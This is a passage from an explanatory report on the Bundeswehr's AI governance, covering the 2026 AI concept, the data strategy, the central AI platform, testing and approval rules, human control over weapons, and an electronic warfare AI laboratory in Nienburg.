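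The strategy therefore gives each "data space", roughly the data in one IT system, an owner. The owner sets quality criteria, such as completeness and integrity, and checks that people meet them. Staff should get the data right when they first record them. To limit costs, the data only have to be good enough for their purpose. A chief data officer, supported by a Data Governance Office, sets the rules for the whole defence organisation.

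The ministry also wanted people to share more data, and the strategy expressly allows this inside and outside the defence organisation where data protection and security rules permit. Central "data hubs" manage data from creation to deletion, and a catalogue records who holds which data and which source is authoritative. The ministry argued that analysts should be able to use data beyond its original purpose because they may find connections nobody was looking for.

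The work was to begin with the business software that holds logistical and administrative data, then move to other data spaces. This order helps with maintenance and spare parts more than with AI for reconnaissance, which needs radio signals and images.

None of these tasks went to the centre, which did not yet exist. Its closest link to them is the digitalisation platform, which is meant to make data available across projects through the Bundeswehr's private cloud. The centre's competence centre for the analytics and simulation cluster states the requirements for services that analyse such data. The centre therefore helps shape the tools, but no public document makes it responsible for the data.

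The strategy was due for review by 13 October 2026. In April 2026 the ministry was aiming to use a revision to merge data management with AI management.

### The AI concept

BMVg's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) contains the main rules for developing, introducing and using AI throughout the defence organisation. The concept, numbered K-9000/102, took effect on 9 April 2026. The public version is largely based on a classified one. Lieutenant General Michael Vetter, the ministry's chief information officer, approved the concept as head of its Innovation and Cyber department.

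The ministry wants to enable responsible use of AI without greatly restricting or delaying it. Anyone assessing the risks of an AI system must also consider the risks of not using it, such as falling behind an opponent or lacking the staff to do the work by hand.

The concept divides the main roles as follows:

- The ministry's chief AI officer steers the subject at the strategic level and leads a council on AI.
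- The Bundeswehr's chief AI officer coordinates the practical work and is a member of the council.
- The council sets principles, drafts strategies and regulations for AI, and maintains an overview of the field.
- CIR coordinates how the different parts of the Bundeswehr use and develop AI, and leads the introduction of the infrastructure for it.
- BWI is to run the central AI platform.

The services and offices look for uses of AI in their own fields and remain responsible for their procedures and information. The two AI officers can coordinate them, but the concept gives neither officer the power to take over their decisions.

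The concept assigns no task to the ZDigBw or KdoCIR by name. Both appear only in the list of abbreviations, which may be left over from the classified version. BAAINBw does not appear, although the list includes the organisational area it belongs to. CIR's tasks would suit the centre, which plans the service's digital capabilities and has its own programmers. But CIR could also assign these tasks to KdoCIR or another unit, so the concept is weak evidence of what the centre does.

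### The AI platform

The centre's clearest influence on AI is through the cluster programme for analytics and simulation. BMVg wants this programme to pay for most AI services that several clusters or organisational areas use. The programme also covers the planned central platform, the "A&S Service Mesh", which has separate environments for experiments, development, testing and regular operation to keep unfinished models out of working systems.

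Developers are to train or adapt a model on the central platform and test it there. The Bundeswehr then sends it to a vehicle, ship or aircraft, where onboard computers can run it even if the connection fails. Data from the operation go back to the developers, who retrain the model and send out an update. The platform will use the private cloud. Retraining will need a lot of computing power and electricity, which the planners of the infrastructure cluster have to take into account.

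In April 2026 the ministry described BWI's operation of the platform as a future task and wrote that work on the possible uses of AI was only beginning.

The teams for each cluster also have to settle whether the EU's AI Act applies to their systems. The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so use by the Bundeswehr is not enough on its own. Software that analyses an enemy's radio traffic would be exempt, but if the forces lent it to a civilian relief operation, that use would come under the Act. The ministry wants teams to decide on the exemption as early as possible and record the decision in the cluster programme. The centre's specialists will probably be involved, because they draw up the requirements.

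### Testing and approval

Developers have to keep the data for training, validation and final testing permanently separate. Otherwise a model could do well simply because its training data included the test cases. People who were not directly involved in development must carry out the validation. The centre is well placed to meet this rule, since its programmers and testers work in different departments.

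The final test has two parts. High-risk systems must pass "zero-failure" tests, a minimum standard that allows no mistakes. Quality tests then measure how good the model is. The concept lists accuracy and the F1 score as example measures.

The difference between them matters when the thing to be found is rare. Suppose that 100 out of 10,000 radio signals come from an enemy. A model that never raises an alarm is right about 99 percent of the signals, but it is useless. The F1 score combines precision (P), the share of alarms that are correct, with recall (R), the share of enemy signals that the model finds:

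F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

If a better model raises 120 alarms and 80 are correct, P is 0.67, R is 0.80 and the F1 score is about 0.73. Its accuracy is 99.4 percent, hardly higher than that of the useless model, whose F1 score is zero.

A conformity check follows the tests and covers the law, ethical standards and NATO's principles for responsible AI. The system then needs a *Genehmigung zur Nutzung*, a permit for use. Weapons with AI components also go through a separate legal review under the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The concept does not state which office carries out the conformity check. BAAINBw is an obvious candidate for at least part of the approval process because it is already responsible for operational readiness.

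A retrained model must be validated again, and a substantial change requires another conformity check. But the ministry wants to update models during missions and to adapt weapon systems fairly often. Its solution is to automate much of the testing and monitoring. Project teams submit a standard procedure for certification and then use it for later versions. Without such a procedure, the centre's testers could easily hold up its programmers.

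When the concept appeared, the ministry had not yet written its detailed regulation on AI risk management, and there was no checklist for regular audits.

### Human control

The Bundeswehr (2026) says on its page about ethical standards for AI that people should continue to make the important decisions, with AI systems supporting them. The concept follows the same principle but allows more freedom in applying it than this summary suggests. The BMVg distinguishes human control from human interaction and does not require a person to intervene every time a weapon is used. Combat in the air or at sea, far from civilians, may require less interaction than combat in a city.

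Control then depends largely on what people do beforehand. They must understand how the weapon works and how its surroundings affect it, and set the mission's aim, target types, area and duration. A responsible chain of command must remain in place throughout. Germany and France are promoting these conditions internationally, but states have not agreed on what human control means in practice.

In the drone trial of spring 2026, a munition could continue without a connection once an operator had approved its target. This can be compatible with the concept if the operator has enough information to judge the target and the limits on the mission still hold after the connection is lost. Programmers therefore have to build some of the control into the software, such as by letting a commander restrict the area in which a drone may attack. They also need to make the software record what the system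 does, because the ministry requires a complete log of decisions in safety-critical applications.

### The centre's own AI projects

The tool for open data is part of "Von IRec zum offenen Datenraum", the project listed in AFCEA's 2023 exhibit guide. No outside partner, AI method or measured result is publicly known.

The project would be harder to bring into regular use under the 2026 concept. The ministry requires a data protection assessment before it introduces an AI system, and openly available data often contain information about private individuals. It also wants training data to come from many independent and trustworthy sources. A tool that simply collected as much internet data as possible would not meet that standard, because the data may include deliberate disinformation and several websites may be repeating the same claim.

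C2-UMS Bw, the drone control software, is a less certain case because it is unclear who wrote it. The AI in a drone may also come from the drone's manufacturer.

The centre has a broad official task but very few known projects. Some of its work may be classified, and planning work produces requirements and advice, which the public rarely sees. The small number of known projects is therefore poor evidence that the centre has done little, but those projects don't show that it has an AI system in regular use.

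### The laboratory in Nienburg

CIR's best-known AI laboratory is in Nienburg, Lower Saxony. It belongs to Electronic Warfare Battalion 912 and is separate from the centre. The Walsroder Zeitung's *Nienburg* reported in October 2026 that the laboratory had existed for two years as part of the battalion. Its head, whom the newspaper identifies only as Major Grigorii for security reasons, said the team uses machine learning to automate routine tasks for reconnaissance staff.

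The laboratory looks for patterns in very large amounts of data from the electromagnetic spectrum. Soldiers need to know who is transmitting, what they are transmitting and which systems are aimed at them. According to Grigorii, the problem dates back to the 1950s and has grown exponentially. Software can group similar signals by features such as frequency and timing, so that analysts have fewer to examine by hand.

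The Bundeswehr cannot simply use existing AI models for this, because much of the data is sensitive and decisions based on the results can have serious consequences. Instead, the small team develops its own solutions and tests them with the battalion on military training areas, as the Bundeswehr's *Kleines Team entwickelt Künstliche Intelligenz für die Elektronische Kampfführung* (2026) explains.

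The Cyber Innovation Hub's undated web page *Laboratory for artificial intelligence* adds a second field of work, calculating flight routes. It also puts more emphasis on training soldiers in digital skills such as managing databases.

The laboratory has an advantage over the centre because its developers work in the same battalion as the people who will use their software. A soldier who gets too many false alarms can tell them directly. The centre has planners who could turn a successful experiment into a requirement for the whole Bundeswehr, and testers who had no part in developing it. Cooperation would make sense, especially as the concept gives CIR the task of finding synergies, but there is no public evidence of it. The laboratory's error rates are not public.

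### An outside view

The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a political foundation close to Germany's Christian Democrats, is concerned that the Bundeswehr could be too hesitant. Its paper *Mehr KI für Verteidigung und Resilienz* calls for clear responsibilities and basic trust in the forces' own AI-supported capabilities, so that decisions and innovation do not stall. It proposes six areas for a Bundeswehr AI strategy, from ethics and law to autonomous systems and business planning. The foundation assesses the Bundeswehr as a whole, so its criticism applies to the centre only indirectly.

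The ministry shares part of this concern. Its concept treats the failure to use AI as a risk and creates the two AI officers and their council. But it leaves existing responsibilities in place and adds a layer of coordination, which is probably more cautious than the foundation would like. An office that wants to introduce an AI system still has to deal with the planners, the procurement office and BWI.

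The two also differ in emphasis on trust. BMVg lists excessive trust among the risks of AI and worries that staff will lose skills they would need if a system failed, so they must keep practising without AI in critical areas. BMVg has the better argument while so few results are public, because soldiers can reasonably rely on a model only if they know how often it is wrong and under what conditions.
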